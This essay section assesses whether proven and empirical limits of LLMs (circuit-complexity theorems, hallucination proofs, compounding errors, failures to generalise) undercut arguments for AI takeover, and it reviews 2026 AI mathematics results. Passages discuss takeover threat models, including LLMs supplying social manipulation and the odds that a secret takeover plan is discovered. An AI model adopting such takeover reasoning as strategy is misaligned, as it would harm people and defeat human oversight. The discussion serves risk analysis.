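Suppose a user asks an LLM with a code interpreter to multiply two twenty-digit numbers. The model writes a one-line program, and the interpreter returns the exact product. People wrote the interpreter by hand, but the network had to recognise what the problem required and write a correct program. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that can multiply long numbers may rely on tools like this.

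The work is divided differently when a language model is used with the proof checker Lean, because the model writes the proof and Lean checks whether each step follows. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Lean could not have come up with this proof by itself, but nobody could have trusted such a long argument without it.

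External memory affects what a network can compute, as well as what it can recall. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a small fixed set of rules with an unlimited tape to write on. The rules can do very little without the tape. Similarly, a proof about what a network can do in a single pass does not apply to the same network when it can write notes, read them back and continue.

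A team of agents can consist entirely of copies of the same LLM, without anyone having trained the team as a whole. One copy proposes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and ordinary software passes messages between them. The team may catch errors that a single copy would miss, but the copies may also share a blind spot, which adding more copies would not remove.

There is no obvious place to draw the line between such systems and pure deep learning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) describes a multiplication network with only 321 adjustable weights. The network learns a single local rule for updating a grid of numbers, much like one step of long multiplication. A program then applies the rule repeatedly, rounding to whole numbers each time. Wei trained the network on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, and it made no mistakes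 in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. A transformer with the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the step on larger numbers.

Wei calls this network "neuro-symbolic" because training produces the rule and a fixed procedure repeats it. But an LLM writes a chain of thought in much the same way, with a simple program that picks each token and runs the network again. If rounding and repetition are enough to make a system a hybrid, then every chatbot is a hybrid. Critics of deep learning also disagree about the boundary. Sublime classes AlphaGo as deep learning, although it combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, while Marcus puts comparable combinations outside deep learning.

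This creates a dilemma for the argument from limits. If an LLM with tools counts as deep learning, limits proved for a bare network do not carry over to it, and premise 2 needs other support. If it does not count, premise 2 may be true, but it is not about the systems people use. In that case, premise 5, that nothing else will soon supply what LLMs lack, is already in doubt.

A critic could avoid this objection by finding a weakness that tools do not repair. A calculator does not help a model that fails to use it when a problem requires multiplication, and the proof assistant Lean cannot check whether a political strategy is sound. If deep learning could never produce good judgement in long projects whose results no program can verify, a system built around an LLM would probably have the same limit.

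### The neurosymbolic reply

Marcus agrees that the new systems are not pure deep learning. He concludes that "the paradigm has changed", and regards the systems as proof that he was right. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. He found a 3,167-line file at its centre, much of it one big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus calls this neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs that follow explicit rules. He has argued for such combinations for 25 years. He puts Code Interpreter, a tool that lets an LLM run programs, in the same category, along with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's systems for mathematics.

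Better evidence comes from a Tufts University robotics experiment that Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of blocks one at a time without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A hybrid of neural networks and a symbolic planner solved a three-block version 95 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the best model without a planner. On a four-block version that was new to it, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the other models never did. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. However, the puzzle's rules can be stated in one sentence, and Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built. Combining the two approaches in an all-purpose system remains "a formidable challenge", according to Scientific American.

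The Claude Code example is less convincing. Large programs of all kinds contain hundreds of if-then branches, and counting them does not show which part of the system supplies the ability. Running the same program with a weaker model would be more informative. Marcus himself singles out "version 4.6" for praise, which is a version of the Claude model, not the software around it.

But if Marcus is right, companies are already selling some of what pure LLMs lacked. Each success of a hybrid then strengthens his scientific case, but it also counts against premise 5 and so weakens the reassurance that people draw from that case. The Tufts hybrid even improved on planning, the weakness that contributed most to Baum's low estimate.

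The remaining argument is that much is still missing. Marcus calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point and says that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes. He thinks trustworthy AI will also need advances in knowledge, reasoning and world models. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he adds that formal checking is hard outside mathematics. These points support "not soon" much better than "never", and how soon depends on how fast developers add the missing parts.

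### LLMs as components

Baum thought combined systems were riskier than LLMs alone. Besides the Diplomacy player, he described an LLM that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out using AI models from Hugging Face's library, and another that operates chemistry software designed by human experts. He suggested that in a takeover an LLM might supply the social manipulation and some of the economic productivity, while other kinds of AI supplied the strategizing and intelligence amplification.

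Baum says the LLM could be the main part or a minor one, depending on the system. He thinks LLMs may contribute to the risk of takeover mainly as components of such systems, and he calls for more detailed analysis of these systems, "perhaps most importantly" among his proposals for research. His 2024 paper spends half a page on them, and they include all the leading coding agents of 2026.

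## Limits that can be proved

Researchers have proved several theorems about what LLMs cannot do. A takeover would be a contest between AI systems and people, so a theorem supports the argument from limits only if it limits LLMs more than it limits people. A theorem that applies to every computer gives no reason to doubt deep learning in particular, and it would favour people only if they can do things that no computer can.

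### A single pass through the network

Theorists study what a transformer's fixed number of layers rules out by comparing the network with a circuit, which is a set of gates joined by wires. Each gate turns some 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path through it, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

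TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow, but only polynomially (like the square or cube of the input's length, for example), and the depth must stay the same. The circuit can therefore do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The theorist replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. Attention requires majority gates because it averages over many tokens. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too.

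The theorem assumes that the number of layers and attention operations stays the same as the input grows. It also assumes that the network stores each number with roughly log n bits for an input of n tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the network would fall into a weaker class without majority gates, and it provably could not tell whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s. With unlimited precision it could do much more, but no real machine has unlimited precision.

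A typical problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is whether two points in a network are connected, such as whether a traveller can get from Oslo to Lima using a given list of flights. The obvious method is to mark every city reachable by a direct flight from Oslo, then every city reachable by a direct flight from one of those, and so on. The number of rounds depends on the network. Shortcuts can reduce the number, but no known shortcut keeps it fixed for networks of every size. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore treats the theorem as evidence that a transformer cannot answer such questions directly.

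It is only evidence, because nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that theorists lack strong results even for circuits of depth three. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is much weaker than an ordinary computer, and they are probably right, but such beliefs sometimes turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture from which researchers had derived many other results about hard problems (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

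The theorem is also about what happens as inputs grow without end. It does not give the length at which a model with a hundred layers starts to fail, and that length could be longer than any input the model receives in practice.

People face a similar restriction when they have to answer immediately. A neuron takes a few thousandths of a second to respond, so an answer given within half a second can depend on only perhaps a hundred steps in a row. An ordinary computer, a person with time to think, and an LLM that writes a chain of thought don't have this limit, because they can repeat a step as often as necessary.

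### What a chain of thought adds

How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which again assume a precision of about log n bits, except that the last row also has versions with unlimited precision:

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
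| About n tokens | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) concluded that many step-by-step reasoning problems may require a chain of thought about as long as the input. A chain of only log n tokens, where n is the input length, adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten.

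The proof for long chains shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the small set of rules with an unlimited tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves along the tape. The next step depends on the symbol the machine is now reading, but the transformer has no tape. It therefore adds up all the earlier moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and uses the symbol written then. Attention can do each of these lookups in a fixed number of layers.

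*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer with a chain of T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, however deep the circuit is.

Polynomial time covers nearly everything computers do in practice, so these theorems do not support premise 2 for models that reason at length. But they also do not show that LLMs will learn to reason well. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they studied expressive power, not learnability, and training may not produce the right weights, as happened in the multiplication experiments. The chain of reasoning must also fit into the text the model can take in at one time, unless the model saves notes elsewhere.

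### A proof that every LLM makes mistakes

Critics often cite a theorem that hallucination is unavoidable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves it with a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose there are three models and three questions, and we define the truth so that the first model gets the first question wrong, the second model the second, and the third model the third. Each model then makes at least one mistake. The same method works for an endless list. Every LLM is a computer program, and a computer can list all the LLMs of a given kind, such as those that run in polynomial time, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training. It can also list all possible questions. If the true answer to question i differs from model i's answer, every model on the list gets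 at least one question wrong. A computer can still calculate the true answers by running each model on its question and changing the answer.

A second version makes the true answer to question i differ from the answers of all models up to number i. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes.

The proof is correct, but it shows less than its title suggests. It counts as hallucination any difference between a model's answers and a truth constructed from those answers to contradict them. Xu and colleagues argue that this formal world is part of the real one, so real LLMs must hallucinate too. That does not follow for the questions people care about, because nothing suggests that the facts of chemistry or computer security are arranged to contradict a list of models. If a computer can calculate a set of facts, the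 program that calculates them gets them all right.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but points out that infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, for example, but a whole number picked at random from the first billion has only a one in 100 million chance of being a power of ten.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example, the halting problem, because its correct answers do not depend on the models. The problem is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. An LLM that always answers must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, somebody could add a table of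 corrections for those cases, and the result would be the program Turing proved impossible.

These results apply to every computer program, whatever its design. They also apply to people if a computer could in principle simulate human thinking. Even if it could not, no person has a general method for solving the halting problem, yet programmers still write useful software.

Xu and colleagues also list tasks that look ordinary but that an LLM running in polynomial time cannot do. One is to write out every string of length n that uses two letters. For n = 50 there are more than a thousand trillion strings, so a person could not do it either. Other tasks are hard only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson felt that a proof was "not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT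 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026), but Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

Even a proof would have little bearing on practical work, because it would concern the hardest cases. Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that existing tools solve many practical cases of these problems, or come close enough. By 2026, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity), he was running out of real-world problems, other than breaking codes, that still needed a fast method for all cases.

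Xu and colleagues allow two exceptions to their theorem. A model that declines to answer does not hallucinate, and the theorem does not cover a model that gets information from a database, a tool or a person as well as from its training examples. They conclude that LLMs should not make safety-critical decisions without such help, and that research into LLM safety is urgent.

### Why models guess

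The theorem of Xu and colleagues gives no idea of how often a model will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues address that question by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors, and use the model as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that is bad at this test will also write false statements. In symbols,

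$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_judge is its error rate on the test, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent.

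Birthdays show how the formula works. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is tiny. No pattern connects a person's name with a date, so a model can tell whether a birthday is right only if it has seen it in training. By the formula, a model that is poor at telling right birthdays from wrong ones will also state wrong ones. To estimate how many birthdays the model has not properly learned, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

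This result depends on δ being small. Pre-training tends to make it small, because a badly calibrated model could reduce its measured error by raising or lowering some of its probabilities. Later training can increase δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A program that answered questions using only a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, although it would predict text poorly.

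The analysis would apply to any system that has to reproduce the statistics of the text it was trained on, and it does not mention transformers or next-word prediction. A person who has never heard a stranger's birthday doesn't know it either, but will usually say so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn to admit ignorance outside school, whereas models are always treated like students taking an exam. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

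"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how certain it should be before it answers. If the threshold is 90 per cent, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80 per cent sure should then abstain, because answering would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1). At 95 per cent, answering would gain half a point on average. This scoring would reward honesty about uncertainty, but it would not supply the missing fact, which the model would have to look up, as a person would.

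A language model can make errors even when it has all the facts it needs. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The network receives text as tokens instead of individual letters, and a chain of thought was enough to recover the letters.

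### Five limits of scale

Mohsin and colleagues bring many of these results together and argue that five limitations will persist however large LLMs become. Hallucination is the first. Besides the two arguments above, they point out that a finite model can hold only a finite amount of information. A model that takes up a trillion bits cannot store the answers to two trillion unrelated yes-or-no questions without mistakes. The same is true of a library or a brain. (Their own proof that each model makes infinitely many mistakes contains a slip, since it relies on the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k. The proof by Xu and colleagues does not have this problem.)

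The second limit is context compression, meaning that models use much less of a long text than they can accept as input. One reason is that long texts are rare in training, so the network gets little practice with distant positions. Another is that attention weights add up to one, so every extra token takes some weight from the relevant one. For a single relevant token to keep half the weight against a thousand equally irrelevant ones, its score must exceed theirs by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of a thousand. Against a hundred thousand, it must exceed theirs by about 11.5, so the required margin grows much more slowly than the text.

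The third limit is reasoning degradation. Mohsin and colleagues argue that training on text rewards a model for writing what usually comes next, whether or not it follows logically, and that its reasoning therefore breaks down on unfamiliar problems. This is a fair criticism of pre-training, but a weaker one of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The other two limits concern information from outside the model's weights. Retrieval fragility affects models that look things up. They can take in only a limited amount of text, and a wider search brings in more irrelevant material. Multimodal misalignment affects models that handle both images and text. Language dominates their training, so they learn too little from the images and sometimes misread them.

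The theorems about computability prove limits that no engineering can remove, but LLMs share those limits with every other computer. The case for the last four limits is much weaker, although the word "fundamental" in the paper's title covers them too. These four depend on how developers currently build and train LLMs, and Mohsin and colleagues themselves suggest remedies, such as better training on distant positions, attention that skips most tokens, and improved retrieval. If this ordinary engineering works, the last four limits are not fundamental.

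### Errors that accumulate

LeCun's best-known mathematical argument against LLMs is about long answers. Each token that an LLM writes might take it off course. If every step goes wrong with probability e, the probability that n steps all succeed is

$$P=(1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the model gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, and through 1,000 steps only about 0.004 per cent of the time.

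| Error rate per step | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops a more hopeful reading of the same formula, shown in the last column. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long manageable. Models can therefore improve quickly at long tasks even while their scores on short tests rise slowly.

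Checking can produce the same improvement without a better model. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps, but a test catches 99 per cent of those errors and the model then repairs them. Errors remain in about 0.01 per cent of steps, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a remaining error rises from almost zero to 90 per cent.

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct. Independence matters because errors concentrated in a few tasks leave the rest unaffected. If a model fails at every step of one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the others, its average error rate is 1 per cent, but it completes 99 per cent of its tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that LLMs' accuracy on long tasks changes from step to step, and that LLMs may correct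 their own mistakes. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform, though a changing error rate can make their performance worse as well as better.

Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's errors cannot be corrected. The best models can now finish week-long software tasks, which involve far more than a thousand tokens. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's includes 73,000 lines of Lean code, and OpenAI's 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). If a model made an average of one error per 10,000 lines, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of writing 73,000 correct lines at the first attempt. The model does not have to succeed at the first attempt, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that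 AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He now admits that he failed to imagine it would find proofs by itself so soon.

The formula applies to people too. An engineer who made an uncorrectable mistake in 1 per cent of steps would almost never finish a bridge, and engineers succeed because they check their work and fix their mistakes. For takeover, the important question is whether LLMs can do this as well as people can in the work that a takeover would involve. Checking is easier in mathematics and programming, which have verifiers, than in political strategy, which has none. Even in mathematics, verification is limited, because the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove.

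Some mistakes also can't be undone, whoever makes them. If a secret plan has 100 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of discovery, it will stay secret only 37 per cent of the time, and better reasoning afterwards can't reverse a discovery. LeCun's formula is therefore a stronger argument against a takeover that depends on secrecy than against a gradual one, in which people openly hand over control and an AI system has time to correct its errors.

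## Generalising beyond the training data

With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can in principle compute anything that a computer can, but training may still not teach it to cope with unfamiliar problems. Many critics see this as the central weakness of deep learning. They argue that a network fits the patterns in its training data, does well on similar cases and fails on new kinds of case. The claim matters for takeover because no AI has ever taken over the world, so the training data contain no successful example to imitate.

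Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on cases that differ in kind from the training examples. For a network trained to add three-digit numbers, a pair of thirty-digit numbers is out of distribution, but a new pair of three-digit numbers is not. People often handle such cases through compositionality, which means combining familiar parts by rule. Anyone who knows English can understand "the dentist apologised to the penguin" on first reading, although probably nobody has written it before.

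### Rules and resemblance

The modern form of the argument dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique of the small neural networks of the time. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They argued that this is because the mind works with symbols, which stay the same when they change places. A network could instead use one neuron for each whole thought, and then it could have one of these thoughts without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a symbol system could be built out of neurons, as computers are built out of transistors, but they thought the symbols would then explain the ability and the neurons would only be a detail of the implementation.

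Their argument shows that nothing about a network guarantees compositionality. It doesn't settle whether training can produce compositionality, which later researchers tested in experiments.

In the 1990s Marcus trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. People who see a few such examples assume that the rule is to repeat the number, but the network, given 1111, answered 1110. Each output neuron had its own weights, and training had only pushed the last neuron towards 0. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it need not fail this way. But Marcus concluded more broadly that networks like his generalise by similarity to their examples and do not learn rules that hold for every case, a view he developed in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had already argued much the same about English verbs,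 as Marcus (2023) recalls in *Math is hard*. Children may learn irregular past tenses such as "sang" by similarity, but the rule "add -ed" works for any new verb, whatever it sounds like.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a larger test for *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their networks had to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. After training on a random selection of about 16,700 of the 20,910 possible commands, the networks got more than 99 per cent of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then changed the training set so that "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every combination. The best network got about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice" right. When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21 per cent.

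These networks were recurrent, the design that transformers replaced, and researchers later overcame both failures using deep learning. In *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples of how to break a long command into short ones. The model then got at least 99 per cent of the long commands right, compared with 16 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought. In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own rules, so that it had to work out new rules from a few examples. It followed instructions in made-up words about as well as people did, and it almost always passed the "jump" test. However, it still failed when the answer had to be longer than those it had practised. Deep learning can therefore produce compositionality, but the network combines parts in the ways its training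 prepared it for.

### Longer sums and taller towers

In "Math is hard", Marcus used multiplication to argue that LLMs had the same weakness in generalising as the neural networks of the 1990s. MathGLM, a two-billion-weight model trained on 50 million arithmetic records, got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5 per cent for ChatGPT. But MathGLM's accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew, whereas a pocket calculator gets every multiplication right. Marcus concluded that an LLM never learns the procedure for multiplying.

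*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri, Ximing Lu and colleagues, investigated why language models fail to generalise, using multiplication as one test. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. The researchers also represented each calculation as a network of small steps. The models were much more likely to be right when parts of that network had appeared in their training data, which suggests that they were combining remembered fragments and had not learned a general method.

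That is good evidence about the models of 2023. It does not show that neural networks can never learn to multiply, because small networks trained later by Wei and by Bai and colleagues did learn to.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple studied a similar question in models trained to reason. They used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, such as the Tower of Hanoi. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size every model scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

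*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude, appeared within days and made two main objections. The first, which is correct, was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models could not have passed. The second was that the models ran out of space, because a tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves and the test required them to write out every move. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models produced one.

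Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained errors. Its objection about space is only partly right. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which would not have fitted within the limit of 64,000 tokens. But the models were already failing at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens if each move takes ten. A more likely cause of these failures is that a single wrong move spoils the answer. A model that made one mistake per thousand moves would fail about 64 per cent of the time on ten discs.

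*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson and colleagues, supports this explanation. They divided a 20-disc puzzle into single moves, gave each move to several copies of a small LLM and let the copies vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, which shows that the same kind of model can follow the rules on a tower far taller than those in Apple's test. People supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment did not test whether an LLM would have thought of them.

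### A test designed to be new

Sums and towers are familiar problems made bigger. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI to test how well a system handles problems it has never encountered. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to other puzzles helps little. Two harder versions have followed.

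| Version | What the solver has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o, 2024: 5%; OpenAI's o3, December 2024: 87.5%; Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Work out several rules that interact | o3, 2025: about 3%; Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn the rules and the aim of a small game by playing it without instructions | Best models at launch, March 2026: under 1% |

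Scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI rose too high for such puzzles to be impossible for deep learning. But o3, which had trained on many of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, fell from 87.5 per cent on that version to about 3 per cent on the second, whose harder puzzles people could still solve. Scores fell almost to zero again on the third version, although people could solve all of its games. Progress on one kind of novel problem has not automatically carried over to the next. The launch scores for ARC-AGI-3 come from models that preceded the mathematical breakthroughs later that year, so they are weak evidence about the systems that existed in December.

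### The mathematics of 2026

Famous unsolved problems are in one respect a better test of generalisation than puzzles, because the answers cannot be in the training data if nobody knows them. AI systems solved several of these problems in 2026.

The earliest, in May, was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: how many pairs of n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that the number can grow as fast as n raised to some fixed power above 1. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). People had developed the mathematics that the model drew on, but the mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said that the solution itself had not been credited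 to a human, "and nor should it be in my view".

Mathematicians had long asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by producing infinite speeds. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The human contribution is in dispute. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took on the problem after hearing that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations. According to Williams, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November that requires no outside force, and they too had relied heavily on AI.

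The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In Aaronson's simplified version, the number of primes up to n can be estimated by treating each number x as prime with probability 1/ln x, and the error is never much more than √n. There are about 38 billion primes among the first trillion numbers, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by no more than about a million.

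Anthropic first tried the problem that summer by asking an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model failed, but improved the best lower bound on a related question from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The August paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Claude and Alpöge found a proof three months later by another route.

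Alpöge did far more than ask the question. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he was combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the full problem. The proof is based on an argument that settled a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. That argument depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of transformations whose length was the square root of the range of numbers, so a range of a million would need a thousand transformations. From there, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced me".

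People also checked the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the new theorem matched that statement exactly. These checks address the worry that Lean might have certified the wrong theorem.

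Few people expected this. Williams notes that Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of expert forecasters gave only a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

The proof is also evidence about compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Even if every component turns out to be old, a system that could only repeat fragments of its training data would not have fitted them together correctly over millions of lines.

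### Marcus's reply

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were reading too much into it. He argued that Claude could not have done it alone because a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. Claude also had Lean to check its steps, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built up over years. Few other fields have comparable tools. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a brute-force win that did not carry over to much else.

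His claim about guidance is well supported in this case. Quanta Magazine also says that the result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, but that other recent AI results did not. OpenAI released hundreds of solutions in October, and Torres reports that most came from a single prompt. Expert guidance may still be necessary for the hardest problems, but AI no longer generally needs it to produce original mathematics.

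The mathlib library explains less of Claude's success than Marcus suggests. The new proof is roughly eight times as long as the library, so Claude had to write most of what it needed.

Lean's contribution is harder to dismiss. Neuroskeptic points out in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026) that Lean lets a system try many approaches, keep the small results that check out and build on them. Anthropic has not released the full records, so nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed. Aaronson noted in November that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, but none with certificates had. So even the best models still make convincing mistakes in mathematics, and an outside check catches them.

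The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Engineers built Deep Blue to play chess, and it could do nothing else, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about medicine. Brute force alone could not have produced the proof, because there are too many possible arguments of that length to try them all. Buckmaster made the same comparison about Navier–Stokes, but to the opposite effect, calling it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", which Scientific American took to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence.

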